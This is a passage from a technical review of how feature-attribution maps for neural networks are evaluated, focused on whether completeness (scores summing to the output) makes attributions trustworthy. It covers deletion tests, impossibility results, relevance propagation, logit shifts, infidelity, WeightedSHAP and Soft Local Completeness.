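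The likely reason is that removing a solid block hides more than removing scattered pixels, whose neighbours still show roughly what was there. On a set of bird photographs, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels removed were 71% accurate, but those retrained with a random rectangle of the same area removed were only 28% accurate. Neither choice of pixels used any knowledge of the network. This affects the dispute over layers. Maps from deep layers have few positions and look smooth once enlarged to image size, so a good ROAR result for such a map may partly reflect its smoothness.

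### Random weights and object outlines

Researchers can test whether a map depends on the network at all by replacing the trained weights with random ones and computing the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't explain what the network learned, and may only trace edges in the photograph. Passing this test is weak evidence that a map is correct, since it can change with the weights and still give the wrong pixels high scores. The result also depends on how researchers compare the two maps.

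Overlap tests compare a map with a box or outline that people have drawn around the object. In the "pointing game", a method succeeds if its highest-scored pixel falls inside the box. Khakzar and colleagues object that the network may not use the same evidence as people. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and would therefore fail the test.

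Their alternative doesn't need human annotations. They start with an image of random noise and optimise two patches within it. One raises the output for a chosen class, and the other, a "null" patch, leaves that output unchanged whether or not the first is present. They then measure how much of the attribution falls on the null patch. The patches meet these conditions only approximately, as removing a null patch still changed the output by about 7% on average. The images are also highly unnatural, though Khakzar and colleagues argue that an attribution method should be right for any input.

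### Removing parts of synthetic birds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset in which removing part of a bird does not make the image unnatural. It contains computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can redraw any bird without one of these parts. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the redrawn images resemble those the networks were trained on.

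Their "single deletion" test adds up the scores within each of the five parts and compares these sums with how much the logit falls when each part is removed alone. It compares them by rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0.5 means they are uncorrelated. The highest score across 24 combinations of network and explanation method was 0.79. Hesse and colleagues concluded that either existing methods are better at finding important areas than at showing how much each one matters, or an attribution map is too simple a summary of the network.

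Other checks treat a part as important if it holds more than a certain percentage of the total attribution. One removes the important parts and tests whether the predicted class changes, and another keeps only those parts and tests whether the class stays the same. Hesse and colleagues group these checks under "completeness", by which they mean that the explanation covers all the relevant parts. The scores need not add up to any particular total.

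FunnyBirds has two main limitations. Deleting one part at a time treats the parts as if they acted separately, which may not be true of the network, and its cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs. Li and colleagues found that results can differ between artificial and real images. They pasted watermarks that identified the class onto photographs from CIFAR-100, and compared Integrated Gradients with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Grad-CAM did better on the original photographs and much worse on the watermarked ones.

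### Order, relative size and total

In the earlier example, x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), Input × Gradient gives scores of (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3). The output is 1, so only the second pair is complete. Both pairs rank x₁ first, so a deletion test removes x₁ first for both methods, and the output falls from 1 to 0. The two methods get the same result, as they would in any test that uses only the ranking of the scores and not their total.

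A test based on deletion order can't measure whether the scores are in the right proportions either. Li and colleagues compare the scores (1, 2, 3) with (1, 1.1, 100), which give very different impressions of the third input but the same deletion order.

Tests that use relative sizes would distinguish those two maps. They would still not distinguish (2, 1) from (2/3, 1/3), because x₁ has two-thirds of the attribution in both. The table groups the tests by which information from the map they use.

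| Test | What it takes from the map | Does tripling every score change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Order of the scores | No |
| Remove-and-retrain | Order of the scores | No |
| Pointing game | Position of the highest score | No |
| Random weights | Order or size, depending on how the maps are compared | Only if the comparison uses unscaled differences |
| Null patch | Share of attribution on the patch | No |
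| FunnyBirds, single deletion | Order of the parts' summed scores | No |
| FunnyBirds, importance checks | Each part's share of the attribution | No |
| Completeness error | Sum of the scores | Yes |

A faithfulness test depends on the size of the scores only if it compares them with amounts of output, as the infidelity measure does.

Completeness could still help indirectly. A method designed to be complete might also rank the inputs better and therefore do well on deletion tests. But an incomplete method with the same ranking would do equally well, so the result would be evidence for the ranking, not for completeness.

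### A proposal to score the values

In work first released in 2023, Li and colleagues argued that tests should use attribution values as well as their order, and proposed two measures, "soundness" and "completeness". Soundness is the share of the attribution that falls on features the network uses. Their completeness is the share of the useful information that the highlighted features cover, which is again different from scores adding up to the total.

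To estimate soundness, they start with the highest-scored 2% of pixels and add 1% at a time, filling in the missing pixels by interpolation. If a step raises accuracy by less than one percentage point, they count the attribution on the new pixels as misplaced. Soundness is the proportion of attribution that is not misplaced when the network reaches a given accuracy. Pixels that help only in combination with others can be misjudged, which is one reason they add pixels in batches. To measure completeness, they delete every pixel that scores above a threshold and record the fall in accuracy. A larger fall means that the deleted pixels contained more of what the network needs.

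They tested the measures on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using maps from three attribution methods. From each map they made two altered copies, one with attribution added and one with it removed, while hardly changing the order of the pixels. They then plotted a curve for the original and each copy, and measured the distance between the two closest curves. This distance averaged 0.503 for their completeness measure and 0.183 for soundness, but only 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD.

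This shows that the new measures respond to values, though the low figures for deletion and ROAD are almost automatic when the order is kept nearly fixed. It is less clear whether the measures give better scores to the right values. Li and colleagues also tested the measures on a linear model whose correct scores are known. They predicted that removing attribution would lower their completeness measure, but they report that it raised it, and they still conclude that the measures behaved as expected.

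Neither measure compares the sum of the scores with the output. Soundness is a ratio, so tripling every score leaves it unchanged. The completeness thresholds run from 0.1 to 0.9, but when a complete map divides a logit of 23.7 among the 50,176 pixels of a typical input image, the average score is less than 0.0005. Such scores would generally need rescaling before the thresholds could separate them, after which they would no longer add up to the logit. Li and colleagues also set negative scores to zero, which breaks completeness in the additive sense.

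### Tests that rank the same explanations in opposite ways

Even tests that share a general aim can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this with a small model that has four on-off features. The output is 20 when all four are on and 0 when all are off. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

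The analysis compares three explanations on three criteria. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the fall in output from switching off that feature alone. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only the two highest-scored features stay on. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those two are switched off.

| Scores | Sum | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
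|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 18 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 10 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 10 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion, and both criteria measure the same model correctly. The scores (2, 4, 3, 1) select features 2 and 3, which produce an output of 7 on their own, while the scores (2, 1, 4, 3) select features 3 and 4, which produce 6. The first explanation is therefore better on sufficiency. The second is better on comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves an output of 1, while removing features 2 and 3 leaves 5.

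None of the three explanations is complete, because their scores don't sum to 20. The example also shows that a test can depend on the size of the scores and still give a better result for an incomplete explanation than for a complete one. Only (12, 3, 2, 1) has an infidelity of zero, and it sums to 18. Adding 0.5 to each score would make it complete, but would raise its infidelity to 0.25 and leave the other two results unchanged.

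The analysis attributes such conflicts to a failure to specify what the explanation is meant to show about the model. Highlighted features could mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Anyone claiming that one map is better than another therefore needs to state which meaning they intend and how the test removes features. A deletion result alone supports only a claim about dependence, and only for that way of removing pixels.

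The intended use can at least partly settle the choice. The same analysis uses the example of a lender that must give a rejected applicant two main reasons. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving scores of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which sum to the full 9.5. The notice would then name missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of those. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which is more useful to this applicant but sums to 13.5. This method fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the whole penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing and both therefore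 score zero.

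## Does a correct total make the individual scores trustworthy?

The argument for completeness assumes that complete scores account for the whole difference between the output and the baseline output, and that scores which do this show what the network relied on. The first premise is true by definition if "account for" means only that the scores add up to the difference. The second needs support beyond arithmetic, because an attribution map can have the right total and the wrong scores, just as a company's books can balance even if the accountant has charged every payment to the wrong department.

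### Making a bad map complete

Completeness is a single equation, so for an image of 50,176 pixels it leaves 50,175 of the scores free to take any value. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that anyone can make a map complete afterwards by multiplying every score by the required total divided by the current sum. Even a map with the same score everywhere becomes complete this way.

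For the earlier linear model, 3x₁ + x₂ + 2 at (2, 1) with a baseline of zero, the scores must sum to 7. The model's own terms give (6, 1). A flat map of (1, 1) becomes (3.5, 3.5) after rescaling, and (1, 6), which swaps the scores of the two inputs, already sums to 7. All three have a completeness error of zero. Rescaling fails only if the scores sum to zero, and then adding the same amount to every score works instead.

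Multiplying every score by the same positive number, such as three, leaves the results of nearly all the usual faithfulness tests unchanged. Weiss Haddad and colleagues conclude that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, noting that several incomplete methods do well in evaluations. Their own method requires correct totals over many subregions of the image.

One reply is that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed completeness together with other axioms that rule out most rescaled maps. A flat map breaks the dummy axiom because it gives nonzero scores to inputs the model ignores. Rescaled Input × Gradient scores satisfy that axiom but generally break linearity, because the rescaling factor depends on the model.

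This reply depends largely on linearity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a rule that gives nothing to inputs with no effect and divides the total equally among the rest. The rule satisfies completeness, dummy and symmetry, yet it gives (3.5, 3.5) for the linear model. Only linearity, which they call additivity, excludes it. They find this axiom hard to justify because the sum of two cooperative games has no obvious meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The axiom is easier to defend when the model is itself a sum, such as an ensemble that averages several networks.

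Completeness is a strong requirement when combined with the other axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness and dummy together fix the scores of any model that uses a single input. If the model is g(xⱼ), input j must get g(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ′) and every other input must get zero. Linearity extends this to all sums of such functions. For smooth models, they show that the scores equal a gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model also change the scores only slightly, the model's curvature limits that remainder. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call completeness and dummy "overly restrictive". The scores that these axioms force on one-input models also poorly predict how the output responds when the input changes.

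### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Suppose a user wants to use the scores for an input x to tell whether raising one feature would raise the output. A user who ignores the scores and answers "yes" with probability p is right with probability p when the true answer is yes and 1 − p when it is no, so the two success rates always sum to 1. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to improve on such guessing if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

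The proof relies on models that have the same scores but opposite answers. The table shows three models of a single input t. A network with at most two ReLU units can compute each of them when t is positive. The input is t = 3 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Complete score at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2t − 3 ReLU(t − 2) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
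| 1.5t − 1.5 ReLU(t − 2) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each output rises from 0 at the baseline to 3 at the input, so any complete method must give t a score of 3. Raising t to 4 raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged. A user who sees only the score must predict the same effect for all three models. The problem remains if we add the same function of other features to each model, because a linear method scores the two parts separately and adds the results, so the three sets of scores are still identical.

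If the method subtracts an average output over a baseline distribution of inputs, the construction changes the function far from x until the average takes the required value. The construction works only if the model class includes functions whose slope can change between the baseline and x, and at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Completeness is part of the cause here. Input × Gradient gives the three models scores of 3, −3 and 0, and the signs match how each model's output changes as t increases. A complete method can't give those scores, because it must give each model a single score of 3. Gradients are not a general solution either, since the output of a model that bends at t = 3.1 could rise at first and still be lower at t = 4.

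Kumar and colleagues give a similar example for a smooth model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so their input has a Shapley value of 2. Seeing a positive score and an above-average x, they might try to raise x further. But 2 is the model's highest possible output, so any change to x would lower the output.

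The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that trained networks resemble the models in the table. A rule for reading scores could still work on most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing at tasks such as identifying spurious features and advising people on changes that would alter a decision (recourse). Plain gradients succeeded in some of the settings.

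The theorem limits the conclusions that users can draw from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements.

The theorem does not apply to several tasks. If the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's score by the feature's difference from its baseline gives the feature's weight exactly, and the weight determines the effect of any change to that feature. For infinitesimal changes, the gradient gives the effect by definition. For larger changes, the user can run the model on the altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues find that running the model repeatedly in this way can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex, once the user has stated the question precisely.

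### Conserving rules that lose the class

Relevance propagation preserves the total at every layer, but this does not guarantee that the scores reflect the whole network. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that under some conserving rules, the scores barely depend on the later layers, including the one that determines the class.

The clearest case is the z⁺ rule, a version of the relevance propagation method that Bach and colleagues introduced. The rule discards the negative contributions to each unit and divides the unit's relevance among the units that contributed positively, in proportion to their contributions. The shares at each unit are non-negative and sum to 1, so one backward step through a layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. The whole backward pass is a product of such matrices.

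A small example shows the effect of a long chain of layers. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. One explanation starts with all the relevance on class A, and the other starts with all of it on class B.

| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B |
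|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Every pair sums to 1, so the rule conserves relevance exactly, but after four layers the two explanations are almost the same. Each step mixes the scores with non-negative weights, which pulls the possible results closer together. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns any starting scores into the same pattern, and only the overall scale can differ. When the rule also conserves relevance, the total sets that scale, so in the limit the total is the only information from the output that reaches the map.

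They tested this on 200 images with a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and with VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they explained a random class instead of the correct one, the affected methods produced almost identical maps, with a structural similarity close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable for a picture of both animals. Randomizing the later layers' weights also left the affected methods' maps largely unchanged.

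Conservation alone does not cause this failure. Suppose each unit in the example instead passed 200% of its relevance to one unit and −100% to the other. The total would still be 1, but class A would give (2, −1) after one layer and (5, −4) after two, so the two explanations would move apart. Sixt and colleagues stress negative relevance for this reason. However, rules with some negative shares can still converge if the positive ones dominate. In their tests, this happened with a common version that counts positive contributions twice and subtracts the negative ones once.

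DeepLIFT avoids the problem because positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The basic relevance rule, which keeps the signs and is equivalent to Input × Gradient in ReLU networks, also avoids the problem. Integrated Gradients, which averages ordinary gradients, avoids it as well, as do methods such as occlusion and SHAP that only change the input and measure the output. Using the basic rule for the final layers and a converging rule for the rest solves the problem only partly. On VGG-16, the later layers could then brighten or dim coarse areas of the map, but could not change the detail within them.

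Some incomplete methods fail the same tests, including guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass. Completeness therefore neither causes the failure nor prevents it. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the failure went unnoticed partly because most images in the standard datasets contain a single object, so people rarely compared maps for two classes.

In a later reply, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) stops treating such maps as scores. It argues that they represent the input information used in a decision, which could explain why they succeed in detecting spurious correlations. If so, the maps may still be useful, but their exact total has no clear purpose.

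### Adding one function to every logit

Classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so every probability stays the same for every input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that the gradients of the logits can still change arbitrarily. Complete attributions of a logit also change, because they divide up a different quantity.

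Suppose a classifier has a "cat" logit of 3x₁ and a "dog" logit of x₂. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the complete scores for "cat" are (3, 0). Adding −3x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits changes the "cat" logit to 5x₂ and the "dog" logit to −3x₁ + 6x₂. The scores for "cat" are now (0, 5), although the probability of "cat" is still 88%. Both sets of scores have the correct total, but they assign it to different inputs.

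*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on image classifiers. Altering a network this way strongly distorts the attribution maps for its logits but doesn't change the maps for its probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a logit is meaningless on its own, and they list their 2019 paper on full gradients among the works that rely on a single logit.

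Explaining the difference between two logits removes this ambiguity. In the example, the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit is 3x₁ − x₂ both before and after the change, so the scores stay at (3, −1). In general, fᵢ − fⱼ equals log(pᵢ/pⱼ), which depends only on the probabilities. The user must then choose a rival class, and different rivals can give different maps. This is much like choosing a baseline, because both choices set what the prediction is compared with.

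Explaining the log-probability of one class avoids both the shift and the need to choose a rival class. The log-probability's gradient is close to zero when the network is very confident, but Integrated Gradients can still work because it also uses gradients from points nearer the baseline, where the network is usually less certain. Weiss Haddad and colleagues divide up the probability itself, so shifting the logits can't affect their scores.

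These quantities can still have unstable gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to a network's loss, which hardly changes the loss but can change its gradient greatly. Similarly, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to any output changes it by at most 0.001 but can greatly change the Integrated Gradients scores. For the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline, the path runs along x₁ = x₂, where the wave is steepest. The wave adds 10 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 10 from the score of x₂, leaving the total unchanged. Baseline Shapley scores change by at most 0.002 because they depend only on outputs, not gradients.

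The gradients of ordinary classifiers often look sensible, even though the logits can be changed arbitrarily. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because logits also act as an implicit model of what each class looks like, although the usual training objective doesn't require it. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 so that these implicit models matched the data more or less closely, then removed the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. The gradients of the better-matched network identified unimportant pixels more reliably, even when the pixels were removed from images given to the ordinary network. If this account is right, a complete map of a logit may show how much each pixel makes the image typical of its class, rather than how much it helps distinguish that class from others. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding logit gradients for explanation and using probabilities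 or accuracy in deletion tests.

Shifting the input values causes a related problem. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives them different maps because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second, so each map compares the input with a different image. Specifying the baseline as a black image for both networks, instead of as the number zero, makes the maps agree.

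### Shares of the output and effects of a change

A defender of completeness can accept most of these results and reply that complete scores measure each input's share of the output's difference from the baseline. In the table of three models, t is the only input, so its share is the whole difference and the score of 3 is correct. How the output would change if t increased is a separate question. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish attribution from causal effects, which concern what happens when someone intervenes on a feature. They regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

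Completeness also fixes the scale of the scores. If their relative sizes are already right, as they are in the x₁²x₂ example for anyone who accepts the 2 : 1 split, the total determines their actual sizes. It can't correct a wrong split.

Kumar and colleagues question whether shares are a natural form of explanation. Drawing on research about how people explain events, they interpret Shapley values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than the average output?" The average may not be a useful comparison, because perhaps no possible input produces it.

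They also doubt that people would always want to divide the credit. In an example they take from the philosophy of explanation, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. To explain how it differs from a beetle with normal wings, people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, while neither mutation is. Shapley values also favor the temperature, giving it 2/3 of the credit when all three factors are present, but they give each mutation 1/6. The disagreement is over whether the mutations should get any credit.

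When inputs interact, their shares of the total can be uninformative. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value. At (1, 2, 10), the product x₁x₂x₃ is 20, so each feature gets 20/3. But raising x₁ by 1 adds 20 to the output, while raising x₃ by 1 adds 2.

Adding a duplicate column to the data can also change the shares. Suppose A and B are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model is 6AB. When both are 1, the output is 6 and each has a conditional Shapley value of 3. If we add a feature C that exactly copies B, the model's outputs stay the same and the values still add up to 6, but A's value rises to 4, while B and C get 1 each. Kumar and colleagues warn that if B were a protected characteristic and C a seemingly harmless proxy, two fairness audits of effectively the same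 model could report different amounts of influence.

Someone can also exploit this freedom deliberately. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, runs a model on unrealistic combinations of features. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on these combinations, so the explanations made the models look fair.

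The way people use such scores makes these problems more serious. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment.

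## Requiring correct totals for many parts of the input

Completeness constrains only the total of the scores over the whole input. A natural fix is to constrain the totals over parts of the input too. One version requires the scores of every subset of inputs to add up to the model's output when only that subset is present, minus its output at the baseline. Another requires them to add up to the drop in output when only that subset is removed. When the subset contains every input, both versions are the same as ordinary completeness.

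The extra conditions can rule out a bad map. For the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ + 2 at (2, 1), the flat map (3.5, 3.5) is complete. But x₁ alone raises the output by 6 and x₂ alone raises it by 1, so only (6, 1) gives the correct total for every subset.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues use the version with missing inputs. An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every subset S of exactly n inputs,

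Σ_{i in S} φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the inputs in S set to the baseline).

If the input has d parts, sensitivity-d is completeness. Sensitivity-1 describes occlusion.

These conditions can conflict. In the earlier example, x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), removing either input lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires scores of (1, 1), but sensitivity-2 requires a total of 1. Ancona and colleagues' general proof relies on the same conflict, and they conclude that the methods they study all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. Occlusion alone also satisfies every condition for x₁² + x₂², which is nonlinear, so the obstacle is interaction between inputs. The number of conditions also grows much faster than the number of scores. Ten inputs give 1,023 conditions, one for each non-empty subset, but only ten scores.

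Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how close each method comes to giving correct totals. For each input, they drew 100 random subsets of a given size and computed the correlation between each subset's summed scores and the drop in output when those features were removed. They averaged the results over 1,000 inputs and repeated this for subset sizes from one feature to about 80% of the features. Occlusion did best on very small subsets and got steadily worse as the subsets grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT captured the joint effect of many features better. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every subset size, because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

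This test can't measure completeness itself. Tripling every score leaves the correlation unchanged, and only one subset contains all the inputs, so no correlation can be computed at that size.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, which does depend on the size of the scores. Let I be a change subtracted from the input, and let Φᵢ be the score of input i per unit of change. Infidelity is the average, over a chosen distribution of changes, of

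[Σᵢ IᵢΦᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

The sum is the fall in output that the scores predict, and the difference f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall.

If the only change considered is the full step from the input to the baseline, I = x − x′, then infidelity is zero exactly when the products (xᵢ − xᵢ′)Φᵢ add up to f(x) − f(x′). Completeness is therefore the special case with one fixed change. For other choices of I, Yeh and colleagues show that removing one input at a time gives occlusion, tiny changes to single inputs give the gradient, and removing subsets with particular weights gives Shapley values.

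The scores with the lowest infidelity are those of an ordinary least-squares regression, which predicts changes in output from changes in input:

Φ = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))],

where E is the average over changes. With only one fixed change, the matrix E[IIᵀ] has no inverse if there is more than one input. Infinitely many sets of scores then fit perfectly, which is the familiar weakness of completeness.

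In their image experiments, Yeh and colleagues removed square patches and measured infidelity for several methods. All the maps in the table include multiplication by the input's difference from the baseline. Lower infidelity is better, and values can't be compared across columns.

| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
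| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Scores fitted to square patches | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The scores in the last row were bound to be best, because they minimise the quantity in the table. The other rows show that getting the total right for the whole input evidently did little to get the totals right for its parts. Integrated Gradients is complete, yet it was no better than Input × Gradient on CIFAR-10 and clearly worse on ImageNet than guided backpropagation, which is not complete. SHAP, which is also complete, did much better than Integrated Gradients on both datasets where it was tested.

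A small human study had a similar result. Yeh and colleagues built images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attribution maps and guessed which half the network had used. They were right 53% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 88% of the time with scores fitted to minimise infidelity. But the fitted scores had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them by removing either the left or right half of the image, the same two regions people were choosing between.

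In general, what infidelity measures depends on which changes to the input are used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* treats the choice of changes as one of three choices behind any such measure. The other two are what counts as a good result in each comparison and how to combine the results.

### The best fit to the parts can miss the whole

The function "x₁ AND x₂" outputs 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. No pair of scores can match every subset, because each score would have to be 0 while their sum would have to be 1. The closest fit, measured by the sum of squared errors, gives both inputs the same score a by symmetry. The sum is then 2a² + (2a − 1)², which is smallest at a = 1/3.

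| Inputs present | Output | Sum of scores, best fit | Sum of scores, total forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the best fit to all the subsets, the attributions add up to 2/3 instead of 1, so the fit is not complete. Forcing them to add up to 1 gives each input 1/2, which is its Shapley value, and raises the squared error by 50%. Yeh and colleagues' formula for recovering Shapley values also forces the correct total, because its weight for the full set of inputs becomes infinite.

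Whether the total comes out too high or too low depends on the version of the condition. If the scores must match the fall in output when inputs go missing, the target is 1 for each input and also 1 for the pair. The best fit is then 2/3 for each input, which gives a total of 4/3 instead of 1. Someone who wants correct totals for parts of the input therefore has to decide which parts matter most, and an exact total for the whole input is only one possible priority.

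### WeightedSHAP

Kwon and Zou (2022) deliberately gave up the exact total in *WeightedSHAP*. For each input, let Δⱼ be the average change in output when that input joins a set of j − 1 others. The Shapley value is the plain average of Δ₁ to Δ_d. WeightedSHAP allows any non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the AND example, each input has Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ = 1, so its score is the weight on Δ₂. A weight of 1/2 gives the Shapley values, and a weight of 1/3 gives the least-squares scores.

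Kwon and Zou consider the exact total inessential because rescaling the scores preserves their order. Their main complaint is that equal weights can produce the wrong order. This happens in one of their test models, 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both inputs average zero and have a correlation of 0.6. At (0.5, −1) the output is −0.25. Someone who knows only x₁ would expect x₂ to be 0.3 and the output to be 1.05, an error of 1.3. Someone who knows only x₂ would expect an output of −1.9, an error of 1.65. So x₁ predicts the output better, but the Shapley values are 1.35 for x₁ and −1.6 for x₂, which rank x₂ first by size. Putting all the weight on Δ₂ gives 1.65 and −1.3, which ranks x₁ first but adds up to 0.35 instead of −0.25.

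WeightedSHAP chooses its weights separately for each input. For each of several candidate weightings, it ranks the features, reveals them in that order, and adds up the gaps between the expected output and the actual one at each step. It then uses the weighting with the smallest sum. The candidates include equal weights, which produce Shapley values, so WeightedSHAP can't do worse than Shapley values on this measure.

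In a simulation with a linear model and 100 features, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.6, the average sum was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP and 1.65 for Shapley values. Using Δ_d alone gave 1.49, but Δ_d was also the hardest to estimate. Kwon and Zou then tested tree-based models on four regression and eight classification datasets, after tripling the number of features in the real datasets by adding artificial ones. On data about aircraft wing noise, revealing the ten features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest reduced the mean squared error to 0.53. On credit card fraud, its top 14 features were enough to score 0.995 out of 1 at telling fraud from normal payments. The Shapley ranking did not match either result with any number of features.

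These last comparisons use the true answers instead of the model's output, so they differ slightly from the measure used to select the weights. But they still reveal features in the same order and evaluate only the ranking. Rescaling the WeightedSHAP scores would restore the exact total, usually without changing the order. The experiments are evidence against the equal weights that completeness imposes on this family of methods, but they don't show that a wrong total is itself an advantage. Kwon and Zou also found that the best weights depend on the test, and that no single method did best both when adding features and when removing them.

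### Soft Local Completeness

Weiss Haddad and colleagues presented Soft Local Completeness at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025. The method fits scores to the model's outputs for many partly hidden copies of an image, aiming for correct totals without requiring them to be exact.

The method starts by making 1,000 random masks. Each mask divides the image into square patches and shows each patch with probability p, replacing the rest with black. Half the masks use patches 32 pixels wide and half use patches 56 pixels wide. The network classifies every masked image, and the method subtracts the class probability for an all-black image to get a response r(m). The completeness gap for a mask is r(m) minus the sum of the scores of the visible pixels. The method then adjusts the scores over 500 steps of gradient descent to reduce

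(1/2M) Σₘ (1/|m|) × gap(m)² + λ₁ Σᵢ |φᵢ| + λ₂ × (squared differences between neighbouring scores),

where M is the number of masks and |m| is the number of visible pixels. The term with λ₁ favours sparse maps, and the one with λ₂ favours smooth ones.

The weight 1/|m| divides each correction equally among the pixels that the mask shows. If a mask shows four pixels and the total of their scores is 0.8 too low, one full step for that mask closes the gap by adding 0.2 to each score. If it shows only one pixel, that pixel's score rises by the full 0.8. A mask that shows most of the image gives little information about any particular pixel, so it changes each score only slightly.

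A thousand masks impose at most 1,000 conditions on the 50,176 pixels of a typical input image. That is far more than the single condition completeness imposes, but it still leaves most of the map's degrees of freedom unconstrained, so the smoothness and sparsity terms determine which of the remaining maps is selected.

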